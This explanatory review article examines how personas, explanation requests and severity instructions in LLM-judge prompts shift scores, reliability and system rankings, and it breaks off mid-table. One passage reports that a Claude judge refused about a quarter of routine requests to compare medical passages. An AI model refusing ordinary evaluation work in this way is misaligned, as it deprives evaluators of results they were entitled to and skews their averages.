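# How persona and explanation requests change the ratings of LLM judges, and whether system rankings survive

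## What a judge prompt contains and what it means for a result to be stable

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that rates a text or chooses between texts by following a written prompt. Researchers use LLM judges mostly to compare systems. A system is any source of texts, whether a model, one configuration of a model, or a group of human writers. The judge scores a sample of texts from each system, and the evaluator ranks the systems by their average scores. The evaluator writes the prompt, and no standard wording exists. One evaluator may open with a persona, a passage telling the model who it is, such as a hired rater or a strict reviewer. Another may add an explanation request, an instruction to give reasons for the rating. If these choices change the scores, the evaluator needs to know whether they shift every system's score alike or change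 the ranking.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, were among the first to give a model the same instructions, texts and questions that human raters receive. They found that adding a persona or asking for an explanation moved the scores slightly, but human-written stories still scored higher than stories by GPT-2, an early language model. They wanted a substitute for human raters partly because an evaluator can seldom rehire the same people to repeat a study, and people's standards change as they read. The English teachers they hired, for example, needed five to ten stories to settle theirs. Human ratings were also slow and expensive. Each teacher cost US$140 per 200 stories and collecting the teachers' ratings took over a week, while the best model took a few hours and cost less than US$5. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and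 ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference answer, are also cheap, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, point out that these metrics capture judgments about open-ended dialogue or summaries poorly.

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) tracked the shift to LLM judges across 3,334 conference papers on text generation. LLM judges appeared in fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period, so LLM judges have not fully replaced it across the field, though it did collapse in question answering. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against human ratings.

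### The parts of the prompt

In pointwise rating, the judge scores one text at a time, often from 1 to 5. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, a follow-up paper by Chiang and Lee (2023), divides such a prompt into a description of the task, a definition of the quality being rated, the text, and a closing sentence that asks for the rating. Splitting the closing sentence further, into the scale and the output instruction, is useful because evaluators vary them separately. The table lists the parts of the grammar prompt from the story experiment in the order the model receives them, including the two optional additions.

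| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Persona (optional) | "You are a human worker hired to rate the story fragment." |
| Task description | "Please rate the story fragment" |
| Text | the story, between two labels that mark its start and end |
| Criterion | "How grammatically correct is the text of the story fragment?" |
| Scale | "on a scale of 1-5, with 1 being the lowest" |
| Explanation request (optional) | "Please also explain your decision." |
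| Output instruction | none |

The table shows only the first line of the task description. The rest repeats the goal of rating the story fragment, asks for a full and careful reading, and warns that the researchers will reject work from "workers that are clearly spamming the task". The warning is left over from instructions for human raters, so even the version without a persona addresses the model as a hired worker.

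A model given no output instruction answers in sentences, so the evaluator has to extract the rating. Chiang and Lee deleted strings such as "1-5" and "out of 5" from each answer and took the first number left. A score-only prompt avoids this by telling the judge to output nothing but the rating. G-Eval, a method that Liu and colleagues published in the same year, ends its prompt with "score only". The shortest prompts give their instructions in two sentences. One from *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) asks for a coherence rating from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent), then adds "Reply with one number only" and the text to be rated.

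Judge models do not always follow output instructions. When Bellibatlu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which of two medical passages better answered a query, the model refused in about a quarter of the calls, and 22% of its remaining answers did not fit the required format. An evaluator who drops the refusals and malformed answers averages over only some of the original texts, and rewording the prompt can change which ones.

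In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two texts and picks the better one. The prompt still contains the task description, the criterion and the output instruction ("Answer A or B only"), and a persona or explanation request goes in the same places. There is no rating scale, but someone has to choose which text to show first, a choice that doesn't arise in pointwise rating. Many judges favour one position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed judges each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model.

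The two formats can also give different impressions of the same answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models assess 29 pairs of good answers both ways. When the judges scored each answer separately on a ten-point scale, the two answers in a pair differed by an average of 0.19 points under one judge and 0.36 under the other, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly above the other. When asked to compare the answers directly, the same judges still picked a winner in most cases. A pairwise verdict records which answer the judge preferred but not by how much, so a lopsided count of wins may reflect only small differences between the answers.

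### Single verdicts

A claim that a result is "stable" under a change of prompt could refer to the verdict on a single text, a system's average score, the judge's agreement with human raters, or the ranking of the systems. A prompt change can easily affect one of these without affecting another, and much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from studies measuring different ones.

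For single verdicts, the natural baseline is repeat agreement, which is how often a judge gives the same verdict when the evaluator runs the identical prompt again. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured it for twenty-five judges on four tasks and found values from 0.63 to 1.00, with a third of the judge-task combinations at 0.99 or higher. Agreement seems much lower in *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), which ran three open models three times each on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot conversations for pairwise judging. The most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Yagubyan used fifty runs per comparison and found that on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, though some of this may be position bias, since the order of the two answers varied between runs.

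These figures differ less than they appear to. If a judge choosing between two options gives its usual verdict on each item 90% of the time, then 10% of its verdicts depart from the majority, two runs agree on 82% of items, and three runs are unanimous on 73%. A repeat-agreement figure therefore means little without the number of runs used to calculate it.

The first reason a judge can give different scores for the same prompt is sampling. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software chooses one based on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the software samples according to the model's probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most likely token. If a judge assigns a 60% probability to the score "4" and 40% to "3", two runs at temperature 1 will differ 48% of the time. At temperature 0, the judge should answer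 "4" every time.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation but does not eliminate it. Norman and colleagues ran sixteen judges at temperature 0, with stored answers switched off so that every run was fresh. Average test-retest reliability (where 1 means perfect repetition) was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on a harder benchmark. The remaining variation comes from the servers. A provider processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the service is. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. This usually doesn't change the judge's score, but it can when two scores are almost equally likely. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which the company Thinking Machines Lab identifies this varying load as the main reason nearly all hosted models are non-deterministic.

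Evaluators do not always control these settings. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, does not accept an explicit temperature. The software used to send items to the judge can also affect repeat agreement. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent their coherence items directly to Claude Haiku 4.5, repeat agreement was 0.998. It fell to 0.684 when they used an agent harness, a program that passed the items on in batches of fifty and hid the temperature setting.

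Repeat agreement provides the baseline for detecting a prompt effect. If identical reruns change 5% of verdicts, and adding a persona also changes 5%, there is no sign that the persona had any effect. A judge can make the same errors on every run, however, so high repeat agreement does not prove quality. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had both the strongest lean towards one position and the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992.

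### Averages and agreement with human raters

Results for single texts are item-level results, and averages and ranks for whole systems are system-level results. System-level results can hide how individual ratings changed. Suppose a new prompt raises a system's average over 100 texts by 0.3 on a whole-number scale. That increase could mean that 30 texts went up by one point and 70 stayed the same, or that 65 went up by one point and 35 went down by one, so that every rating changed.

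Similar cancelling appears in real data. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten current models rate the sentiment of sentences under twelve combinations of prompt and scale, and compared the results with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. A judge's average was typically off by 0.07 points, while its rating of an individual sentence was typically off by 0.37, about five times as much. These judges are therefore fairly reliable for averages, but less so for filtering individual sentences.

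Agreement with human raters is a separate matter again, and authors report it in several ways. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from 1 (perfectly) through 0 (not at all) to −1 (perfectly, in opposite directions). It ignores a constant shift, so a judge that scores every text exactly half a point above the human raters still gets an r of 1. Cohen's κ measures how often two raters give the same label after subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

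κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Subtracting chance agreement can matter a great deal. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of two raters who choose between two labels and both use the same one 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so 90% observed agreement, though it looks excellent, is slightly worse than chance and gives a κ just below zero.

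Norman and colleagues write that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a κ of only about 0.48, and they attribute the drop to chance agreement of about one third. But with chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.78. A more likely cause is that their 85% excludes comparisons that human raters called a tie, while κ seems to include them. Their advice to report κ alongside raw agreement is still sound, but the size of this gap reflects ties as much as chance.

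### The order of the systems

In most evaluations, the reader ultimately wants the ranking of the systems. The toy table below gives average scores for three systems under two judge prompts, then under the second prompt with one score changed.

| System | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 2, one cell changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| B | 3.8 | 4.1 | **4.5** |
| C | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

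Every score is 0.3 higher under Prompt 2 than under Prompt 1. Comparing scores across prompts would be misleading (B under Prompt 2 ties with A under Prompt 1), but the order within each column is A, B, C. The gap between A and B, meaning the difference between their mean scores under one judge prompt, is 0.3 under both prompts.

In the last column, B has risen by 0.7 and the others still by 0.3. This difference is a prompt-by-system interaction, the part of a prompt's effect that varies from one system to another. B's extra rise of 0.4 is larger than the 0.3 by which it trailed A, so B now leads. A uniform shift of any size would have left the order unchanged. The average shift, which many studies report, is therefore not enough to determine whether a ranking will hold under a new prompt.

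Kendall's τ puts a number on how far two rankings agree. Take every possible pair of systems. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same system ahead, and discordant if they disagree. Then

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs)

Three systems make three pairs. All three pairs are concordant between Prompt 1 and the unaltered Prompt 2, so τ = 3/3 = 1. Changing the cell makes A–B discordant and leaves A–C and B–C concordant, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Pearson's r for the same two columns is 0.91, which most readers would find reassuring even though the top-ranked system has changed.

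τ has blind spots of its own. With three systems and no ties it can take only four values, so a single swap looks drastic. With ten systems there are 45 pairs, and one swap between neighbours leaves τ at 0.96, whether the neighbours are first and second or ninth and tenth. Tied scores are neither concordant nor discordant, and some versions of the formula adjust for them.

Evaluators also compute τ at the item level, counting pairs of texts instead of pairs of systems, and the result can differ greatly from the system-level τ. In the story experiment, τ between the main judge and the English teachers over individual stories ranged from 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the quality rated and on who had written the stories. Agreement between pairs of teachers was no higher, at 0.09 to 0.41. Yet both the judge and the teachers gave the human-written stories higher average scores on all four qualities.

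## The 2023 experiment on human-written and GPT-2 stories

Chiang and Lee chose stories because earlier work had shown that some human raters could tell human-written stories from GPT-2's and others could not. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) collected ratings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks. Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories scored them about as high as other workers scored the human-written ones. One group gave the human-written stories a grammar score of 3.86, lower than the 3.94 given to GPT-2's. Many workers barely read the texts. About 42% of the ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. Workers were better at telling the two kinds of story apart when they saw them side by side.

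Three English teachers rated the two sets a week apart and, without that help, still scored the human-written stories clearly higher on coherence, likability and relevance, though not on grammar. An LLM judge could therefore fail this test, as the crowd workers had. Chiang and Lee wanted to know whether it would do as well as the teachers.

### The stories and the raters

The stories came from WritingPrompts, a collection of about 303,000 story ideas from a Reddit forum, each paired with a story written by a user. Chiang and Lee trained a mid-sized version of GPT-2 on this collection, then compared its stories for 200 ideas held out of training with the human-written stories for the same ideas. They cut every story to under 150 words, ending on a full sentence, so the raters saw fragments. This may have lowered the ratings of the human-written stories, since ChatGPT marked one down partly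 for ending abruptly.

The raters scored four qualities from 1 to 5: grammar, cohesiveness (how well the sentences fit together), likability (how enjoyable the fragment is) and relevance to the story idea. Chiang and Lee hired three certified English teachers through a freelance website to provide the reference ratings. The teachers did not know whether a human or GPT-2 had written each story.

Chiang and Lee used four models as judges: T0, an open model they ran themselves, and three OpenAI models, text-curie-001, the stronger text-davinci-003, and the then newly released ChatGPT. To imitate a panel of three raters, they sampled three answers to each question from every model except ChatGPT, which gave 4,800 answers per model. ChatGPT limited the number of questions per user, so they typed the questions into its website and took one answer to each.

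The table gives the gap for each rater, which here means the average score of the human-written stories minus the average score of the GPT-2 stories. A negative gap means the rater scored the GPT-2 stories higher on average.

| Rater | Grammar | Cohesiveness | Likability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English teachers | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 0.97 |
| ChatGPT | 0.85 | 1.07 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
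| T0 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| text-curie-001 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 both rated the human-written stories significantly higher, in the statistical sense, on all four qualities. But text-davinci-003 scored leniently, with every average between 3.8 and 4.6, and most of its gaps between the two sets of stories were far smaller than the teachers'. On likability, the teachers gave the human-written stories 3.78 and GPT-2's 2.59, while text-davinci-003 gave them 3.99 and 3.84. It put them in the right order, but anyone who saw only its scores would think GPT-2's stories were almost as enjoyable.

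T0 and text-curie-001 showed no clear preference for the human-written stories, but for different reasons. T0 was close to guessing. Its three answers to the same question all matched on only 4% to 10% of the stories, and random picks from 1 to 5 would all match on 4%. text-curie-001 gave nearly everything a score close to 3. On the grammar of the human-written stories, its three answers matched 46.5% of the time, compared with 35% for text-davinci-003. An evaluator who chose a judge by exact repeat agreement on that question would therefore have picked text-curie-001, which couldn't tell the human-written stories from the GPT-2 ones. Krippendorff's α avoids this mistake because it corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's κ does, and also works for three raters. It was 0.07 for text-curie-001 and 0.26 for text-davinci-003.

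ChatGPT also explained its scores without being asked. Chiang and Lee showed the teachers its ratings and explanations for four stories, presenting them as another teacher's, and the teachers mostly found them reasonable. Four stories are too few to establish much, and *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) later found that LLM judges struggled to explain their story ratings.

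The reference ratings for grammar were themselves somewhat unreliable. The teachers had rated all of GPT-2's stories before any of the human-written ones, and reviewers of the paper asked why. Chiang and Lee then had three new teachers rate the 400 stories in shuffled order. The human-written stories still scored much higher on the other three qualities, but their grammar score was 3.89 against GPT-2's 3.88. Since the teachers in the 2021 study had not found a grammar difference either, it's unclear whether a judge should find one.

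### Adding a persona or an explanation request

For the prompt test, Chiang and Lee used only text-davinci-003, because its results resembled the teachers' and it was easier to query than ChatGPT. In one version of the original prompt, they added the hired-worker persona before the task description. In another, they added the explanation request after the question. Everything else stayed the same. The table shows the average scores they reported and the gaps calculated from those scores.

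| Quality | Prompt | Human-written | GPT-2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Original | 4.22 | 4.07 | 0.15 |
| | Persona | 4.29 | 4.01 | 0.28 |
| | Explanation | 4.24 | 4.05 | 0.19 |
| Cohesiveness | Original | 4.54 | 4.26 | 0.28 |
| | Persona | 4.60 | 4.27 | 0.33 |
| | Explanation | 4.61 | 4.32 | 0.29 |
| Likability | Original | 3.99 | 3.84 | 0.15 |
| | Persona | 4.05 | 3.87 | 0.18 |
| | Explanation | 4.15 | 3.98 | 0.17 |
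| Relevance | Original | 4.40 | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| | Persona | 4.55 | 4.25 | 0.30 |
| | Explanation | 4.35 | 4.03 | 0.32 |

The human-written stories lead in all twelve rows. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation for any of these leads. The standard error of a gap, meaning the typical error that comes from having only 200 stories of each kind, is

standard error = √((s₁² + s₂²) / 200)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the scores for the two kinds of story. For likability under the original prompt these are 0.38 and 0.42, so the standard error is 0.040 and the gap of 0.15 is about 3.7 times as large. The other eleven gaps are all larger still in relation to their standard errors.

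The largest change was in GPT-2's relevance score, which rose 0.23 points, from 4.02 to 4.25, when the judge had a persona. The human-written stories' relevance score also rose, by 0.15, so the gap between the two fell only from 0.38 to 0.30.

The size of a rating shift is a poor guide to how much it changes the gap between human-written and GPT-2 stories. The explanation request raised likability by 0.16 for the human-written stories and 0.14 for GPT-2's, which are among the largest shifts in the experiment, but the gap changed by only 0.02. The persona moved the grammar scores much less, up 0.07 for the human-written stories and down 0.06 for GPT-2's, but the gap nearly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.28, because the scores moved in opposite directions.

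This change of 0.13 is the clearest sign of a prompt-by-system interaction in the data, but it is not very strong. It is about 2.2 standard errors if the four averages are treated as independent. That assumption probably overstates the noise somewhat, since the same stories appear under both prompts. But this is also the largest of eight changes, and one in eight could easily look unusual by chance. The other seven are all smaller than one standard error. Even if the effect is real, it is not obviously an improvement, because the persona widened a gap in the judge's grammar ratings that the second group of teachers did not find.

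The human-written stories also stayed ahead on every quality when the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0.7, 0.3 and 0, though the grammar gap fell to 0.08 at temperature 0.

### Mixing prompts

Chiang and Lee concluded that comparisons are meaningful as long as every system is rated with the same instructions. Mixing prompts can nearly erase a difference between systems. In their data, if an evaluator rated the human-written stories for likability with the original prompt, then added an explanation request before rating GPT-2's stories, the human-written stories would score 3.99 and GPT-2's 3.98. When both sets are rated with the same prompt, the human-written stories lead by at least 0.15 with either prompt.

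The opposite mix makes GPT-2 look worse than it should. When the judge is asked to explain its ratings only for the human-written stories, those stories score 4.15 and the GPT-2 stories score 3.84, a gap of 0.31. With the same stories and the same judge, the gap can therefore be almost zero or about twice its usual size, depending on which set gets the explanation request.

Few evaluators would deliberately compare ratings made with different prompts, but it could easily happen by accident if someone copies older systems' scores from a published paper and rates only the new system, using a slightly changed prompt. It is safer to rate the older systems' texts again with the new prompt.

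Changing the judge midway would distort the results even more. ChatGPT was much stricter than text-davinci-003. On all four qualities, it gave the human-written stories lower scores than text-davinci-003 gave GPT-2's stories (2.44 versus 3.84 on likability). An evaluator who used ChatGPT's scores for the human-written stories and text-davinci-003's scores for GPT-2's would conclude that GPT-2 wrote better than people.

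Using the same prompt and judge for every system removes these errors. It does not remove prompt-by-system interactions, so a persona that leads the judge to favour one system's style can still change the ranking.

### What the experiment cannot show

In the abstract, Chiang and Lee describe the results as stable over "different formatting of the task instructions". This is broader than what they tested. They added one sentence at the start of the prompt or another at the end, but never both, and they did not reword the question or change the scale. The persona was also mild, since the original prompt already addressed the model as a hired worker. Another persona, such as a harsh literary critic, might have had a larger effect. They are more careful in the limitations section, where they write that they "cannot guarantee that this is the case for all kinds of modification". They returned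 to explanation requests in their follow-up paper, with different tasks and wordings.

The comparison also involved only two systems, and GPT-2 was a weak one. The teachers rated its stories about a point lower than the human-written ones on three of the four qualities. With two systems, there is only one order to preserve, and the twelve rows of the table are not independent tests of it because they all come from one judge rating the same 400 stories.

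The experiment is too imprecise to show whether rankings of closely matched systems survive. Two versions of the same model might differ by 0.05 points, and a prompt that changed the gap by that much could erase the difference. Chiang and Lee could not have detected such a change reliably, because its standard error was between 0.05 and 0.11. But two similar systems write similar texts, and a persona may well shift their scores by nearly the same amount, so a ranking based on a small gap is not necessarily fragile.

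The second half of the paper contains a close comparison, although Chiang and Lee did not vary the prompt there. They asked ChatGPT, text-davinci-003 and three teachers to rate the fluency of news headlines after three programs replaced some words with synonyms. Researchers use such programs to trick text classifiers. The table shows the average scores.

| Source of the headlines | Teachers | ChatGPT | text-davinci-003 |
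|---|---|---|---|
| Original headlines | 4.55 | 4.32 | 4.33 |
| BAE | 3.01 | 3.71 | 4.16 |
| Textfooler | 2.17 | 2.12 | 3.71 |
| PWWS | 2.16 | 2.42 | 3.62 |

All the raters ranked the original headlines first and BAE second. The teachers rated Textfooler and PWWS almost equally overall, but ChatGPT preferred PWWS by 0.30 and text-davinci-003 preferred Textfooler by 0.09. Chiang and Lee argue that ChatGPT agreed with most of the teachers, because two of the three gave PWWS the higher score. But one of those two did so by only 0.04 points (1.40 against 1.36), while the teacher who disagreed preferred Textfooler by 0.40. It seems fairer to say that the teachers had no common preference. Only the large differences held for both LLM judges, so a small difference may not survive a change of prompt either.

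Chiang and Lee did not test how the two added sentences would affect other judges. ChatGPT's gaps on the stories were at least 0.85 points, so a prompt would have needed a much larger effect to reverse the order. T0 and text-curie-001 had no clear order to preserve. In this experiment, the choice of judge mattered much more than the choice of prompt.

Nobody can now repeat the prompt test on the original judge, so checking whether the result still holds means running it on a different one. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a shutdown date of 4 January 2024 for both text-davinci-003 and text-curie-001. The recommended replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was itself given a shutdown date of 28 September 2026. Chiang and Lee had warned that a provider might update or withdraw a model.

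## Deciding whether to give the judge a persona

Chiang and Lee tested only one mild persona, but evaluators use personas in several ways. Some assign a neutral role, such as "impartial judge" or "search quality rater", without changing the rating standard. Others write a severity instruction, which tells the judge to be strict or lenient. Others describe a particular kind of person, such as a retired nurse or a novice programmer, to learn how such people would rate the texts.

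A severity instruction changes the grading standard, so it should change the scores. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote a strict and a lenient prompt for grading essays from 1 to 5. The strict judge must assume that the essay has flaws, and can give no more than 3 on a criterion without specific evidence of quality. The lenient judge must give at least 3 unless it finds an obvious flaw. An essay with no glaring faults and no clear strengths therefore scores 3 or lower under the strict prompt and 3 or higher under the lenient one. Two teachers following these instructions would disagree in the same way, so lower scores under the strict prompt don't indicate that the judge is unstable.

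The ranking can still change if the stricter standard lowers some systems' scores more than others. Under the strict prompt that Song and colleagues wrote for summaries, any summary with invented facts gets a 1 for consistency. Suppose system A invents facts in 10% of its summaries and system B in 30%, and the rule lowers the score of each of those summaries by two points. A's average falls by 0.2 and B's by 0.6. If B had led by 0.3, A now leads by 0.1. The evaluator asked for harsher treatment of invented facts, so this reversal is not an error, but it would surprise anyone who expected "strict" to lower all scores equally.

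### Neutral roles

Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) ran the most systematic test of a neutral role in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*. They had a version of GPT-4 rate how relevant documents were to search queries, then compared its labels for 3,000 query-document pairs with those of the trained human assessors who had written the queries. The prompt had five optional parts, and switching each one on or off produced 32 templates. The table shows how much each part changed Cohen's κ on average.

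| Optional part of the prompt | Average change in κ |
|---|---|
| Separate scores for topic match and trustworthiness before the overall score | +0.21 |
| A note on which documents count as relevant | +0.06 |
| A fuller description of the search | +0.01 |
| The role "search quality rater" | −0.04 |
| A request to simulate five raters in one answer | −0.13 |

In Thomas and colleagues' results, κ was lower with the "search quality rater" role in fifteen of the sixteen pairs of templates that differ only in the role. They had expected the role to help, because the term comes from Google's published rating guidelines and they hoped the model would draw on those guidelines. They also write that the role and the five simulated raters improve κ when used together, but κ was 0.38 with neither and 0.20 with both, the lowest of all 32 templates.

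Asking for separate scores on named aspects helped about five times as much as giving the judge a role hurt. Thomas and colleagues suspect that the benefit came more from working in steps than from the two aspects they chose.

Thomas and colleagues then took the best template, which had no role, and reworded its instructions in 42 ways without changing their meaning. Across these versions, κ ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. An effect of 0.04 is small compared with that range, so a comparison of one persona with one control prompt may mostly measure chance effects of wording. Their result for the role is more convincing because they averaged over sixteen pairs of templates, though they used the same sentence to assign the role every time. Choosing a prompt by testing it on human labels worked. In all 1,000 random splits of the data, the template that scored best on one half beat the plainest template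 on the other.

Thomas and colleagues also used the best template to rank 110 entries from a search-engine competition. Kendall's τ between this ranking and the one based on human labels ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the measure of search quality. An earlier study with other data found a τ of 0.94 between rankings based on two sets of human labels. Thomas and colleagues did not rank the entries with a second template, so their results do not show whether the role affects the order.

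A newer model gave a similar result for a neutral role. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 review 7,083 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, using ten different prompts. On a scale from 1 to 10, its scores averaged 1.33 points above the human reviewers' with the neutral prompt and 1.36 points above with a domain-expert prompt that asked for attention to technical depth. Agreement with the human reviewers on the papers' ranking also barely changed.

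An expert role gives the model no new expertise, which is one reason to expect little from it. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on models that answer questions instead of judging. The roles made answers look more professional and better structured, but less readable and less direct, and the overall differences in quality were small. A role probably helps a judge even less, because a score has no style to improve.

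### Personas and verdicts on right or wrong answers

Even a severity instruction should make no difference if the judge has an answer key, because the answer either matches the key or doesn't. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested this with small open models in *SLMJURY*. Two models, one of which (LLaMA-3.1-8B) also served as a judge, each answered 32,412 problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning, giving 64,824 answers to judge in each configuration. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, then declared the model's answer correct or incorrect. A program determined which verdicts were right.

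Laddha and colleagues gave five judges six personas: a strict academic reviewer, a lenient teacher, an industry professional, a logic-focused evaluator, a safety auditor and a judge of helpfulness. They tested each judge with a limit of 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, and with a limit of 8,192 tokens, where it reasoned first. The table shows each judge's accuracy in percent, with the range from its worst persona to its best.

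| Judge | Tokens | No persona | Worst persona | Best persona | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10 | 89.51 | 89.32 (safety) | 89.40 (lenient) | 0.08 |
| | 8,192 | 87.93 | 87.75 (strict) | 88.24 (helpfulness) | 0.49 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 89.55 | 89.33 (lenient) | 89.88 (logic) | 0.55 |
| | 8,192 | 87.17 | 85.90 (lenient) | 87.26 (strict) | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 87.56 | 88.35 (industry) | 89.74 (logic) | 1.39 |
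| | 8,192 | 87.81 | 87.71 (strict) | 88.01 (industry) | 0.30 |
| Phi-4-mini | 10 | 88.22 | 86.69 (helpfulness) | 87.75 (safety) | 1.06 |
| | 8,192 | 87.61 | 75.70 (strict) | 87.44 (helpfulness) | 11.74 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10 | 86.79 | 76.59 (lenient) | 87.08 (logic) | 10.49 |
| | 8,192 | 83.70 | 78.34 (strict) | 84.49 (industry) | 6.15 |

Personas hardly changed the performance of the two largest judges, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. The lenient persona lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's performance by more than ten points when it had to answer at once. That persona calls for partial credit, which a judge limited to "correct" or "incorrect" cannot give. Laddha and colleagues think the weaker model began to accept any reasonable attempt. The strict persona caused a similar drop for Phi-4-mini when it could reason at length, perhaps by leading it to reject correct answers.

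They also suggest that a persona can influence the judge more when the judge's reasoning is longer. The range grew for Phi-4-mini, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B but shrank for LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, so the effect seems to depend on the judge.

The range covers only the prompts with a persona, so it can understate the effect of adding one. Every persona raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's quick verdicts, by 0.8 to 2.2 points, and lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-mini's, by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

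Accuracy, like an average, can stay stable even when individual verdicts change. Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by 0.08 points, a net difference of about 52 of the 64,824 judgments, but many more verdicts could have flipped in both directions and cancelled out.

But a judge can lose accuracy without changing the ranking. Suppose one system answers 80% of the problems correctly and another 60%, and a lenient judge accepts a quarter of each system's wrong answers. Their scores rise to 85% and 70%. The weaker system gains more because it has more wrong answers, but it can overtake the stronger one only if the judge accepts a larger share of its wrong answers. That could happen if its wrong answers look more plausible.

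These results probably understate how much personas can change ratings. The basic prompt gave the judge the answer key and told it to look only at the final answer, so the industry persona's preference for short answers and the safety persona's preference for cautious wording could have little effect. In open-ended rating, those preferences would become extra criteria, and a system that writes at length could lose points for it. Laddha and colleagues did not test the personas on open-ended rating, and a judge that does well on correctness may not do well there. Across their sixteen judges, accuracy on correctness correlated strongly with agreement with human ratings of summaries (r = 0.84), but less strongly with agreement with much larger models on MT-Bench conversations (r = 0.61). Phi-4, the most accurate judge on correctness, ranked ninth on MT-Bench.

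### Strict and lenient judges in open-ended rating

Song and colleagues tested severity instructions on 600 Korean essays and 700 English news summaries, using six small or mid-sized judges. The table shows the average scores and Spearman's ρ with the human ratings. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed from ranks instead of scores.

| Rater | Essays: average | Essays: ρ | Summaries: average | Summaries: ρ |
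|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | | 4.29 | |
| Judge, ordinary prompt | 3.35 | 0.504 | 3.94 | 0.458 |
| Judge, strict prompt | 2.73 | 0.499 | 3.67 | 0.447 |
| Judge, lenient prompt | 3.57 | 0.478 | 4.23 | 0.417 |

The strict prompt lowered the average essay score by 0.61 points but changed ρ by only 0.005, which is well within chance. Song and colleagues conclude that leniency has only about a tenth of the effect of strictness. They get this ratio because they measured both shifts from the human average, which is close to the lenient judges' average. Measured from the ordinary prompt, the lenient prompt raised essay scores by 0.23 and summary scores by 0.29. The increase for summaries is slightly larger than the decrease from the strict prompt, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the ordinary summary prompt already described the judge as "strict and consistent".

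Pairing a strict judge with a lenient one did not cancel the bias. The two judges read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own over four rounds, and their final scores were averaged. The essays averaged 2.90, well below 3.15, the midpoint between the scores the strict and lenient judges gave alone. ρ fell to 0.424. Two neutral judges who followed the same procedure reached 0.451, also below the single judge's ρ, so the discussion itself seems to have caused some of the drop.

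*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models as peer reviewers, having them rate versions of 120 ICLR papers from 1 to 10 under a standard prompt and a strict one. The strict prompt doesn't assign a persona. It requires concrete evidence for a high rating and instructs the judge not to reward presentation unless it affects the scientific assessment.

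| Judge | Standard prompt | Strict prompt | Change | ρ between the two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.45 | 4.76 | −0.69 | 0.946 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.97 | 4.21 | −0.76 | 0.938 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.70 | 6.52 | −1.18 | 0.788 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.37 | 4.43 | −1.94 | 0.869 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 6.98 | 4.75 | −2.23 | 0.768 |

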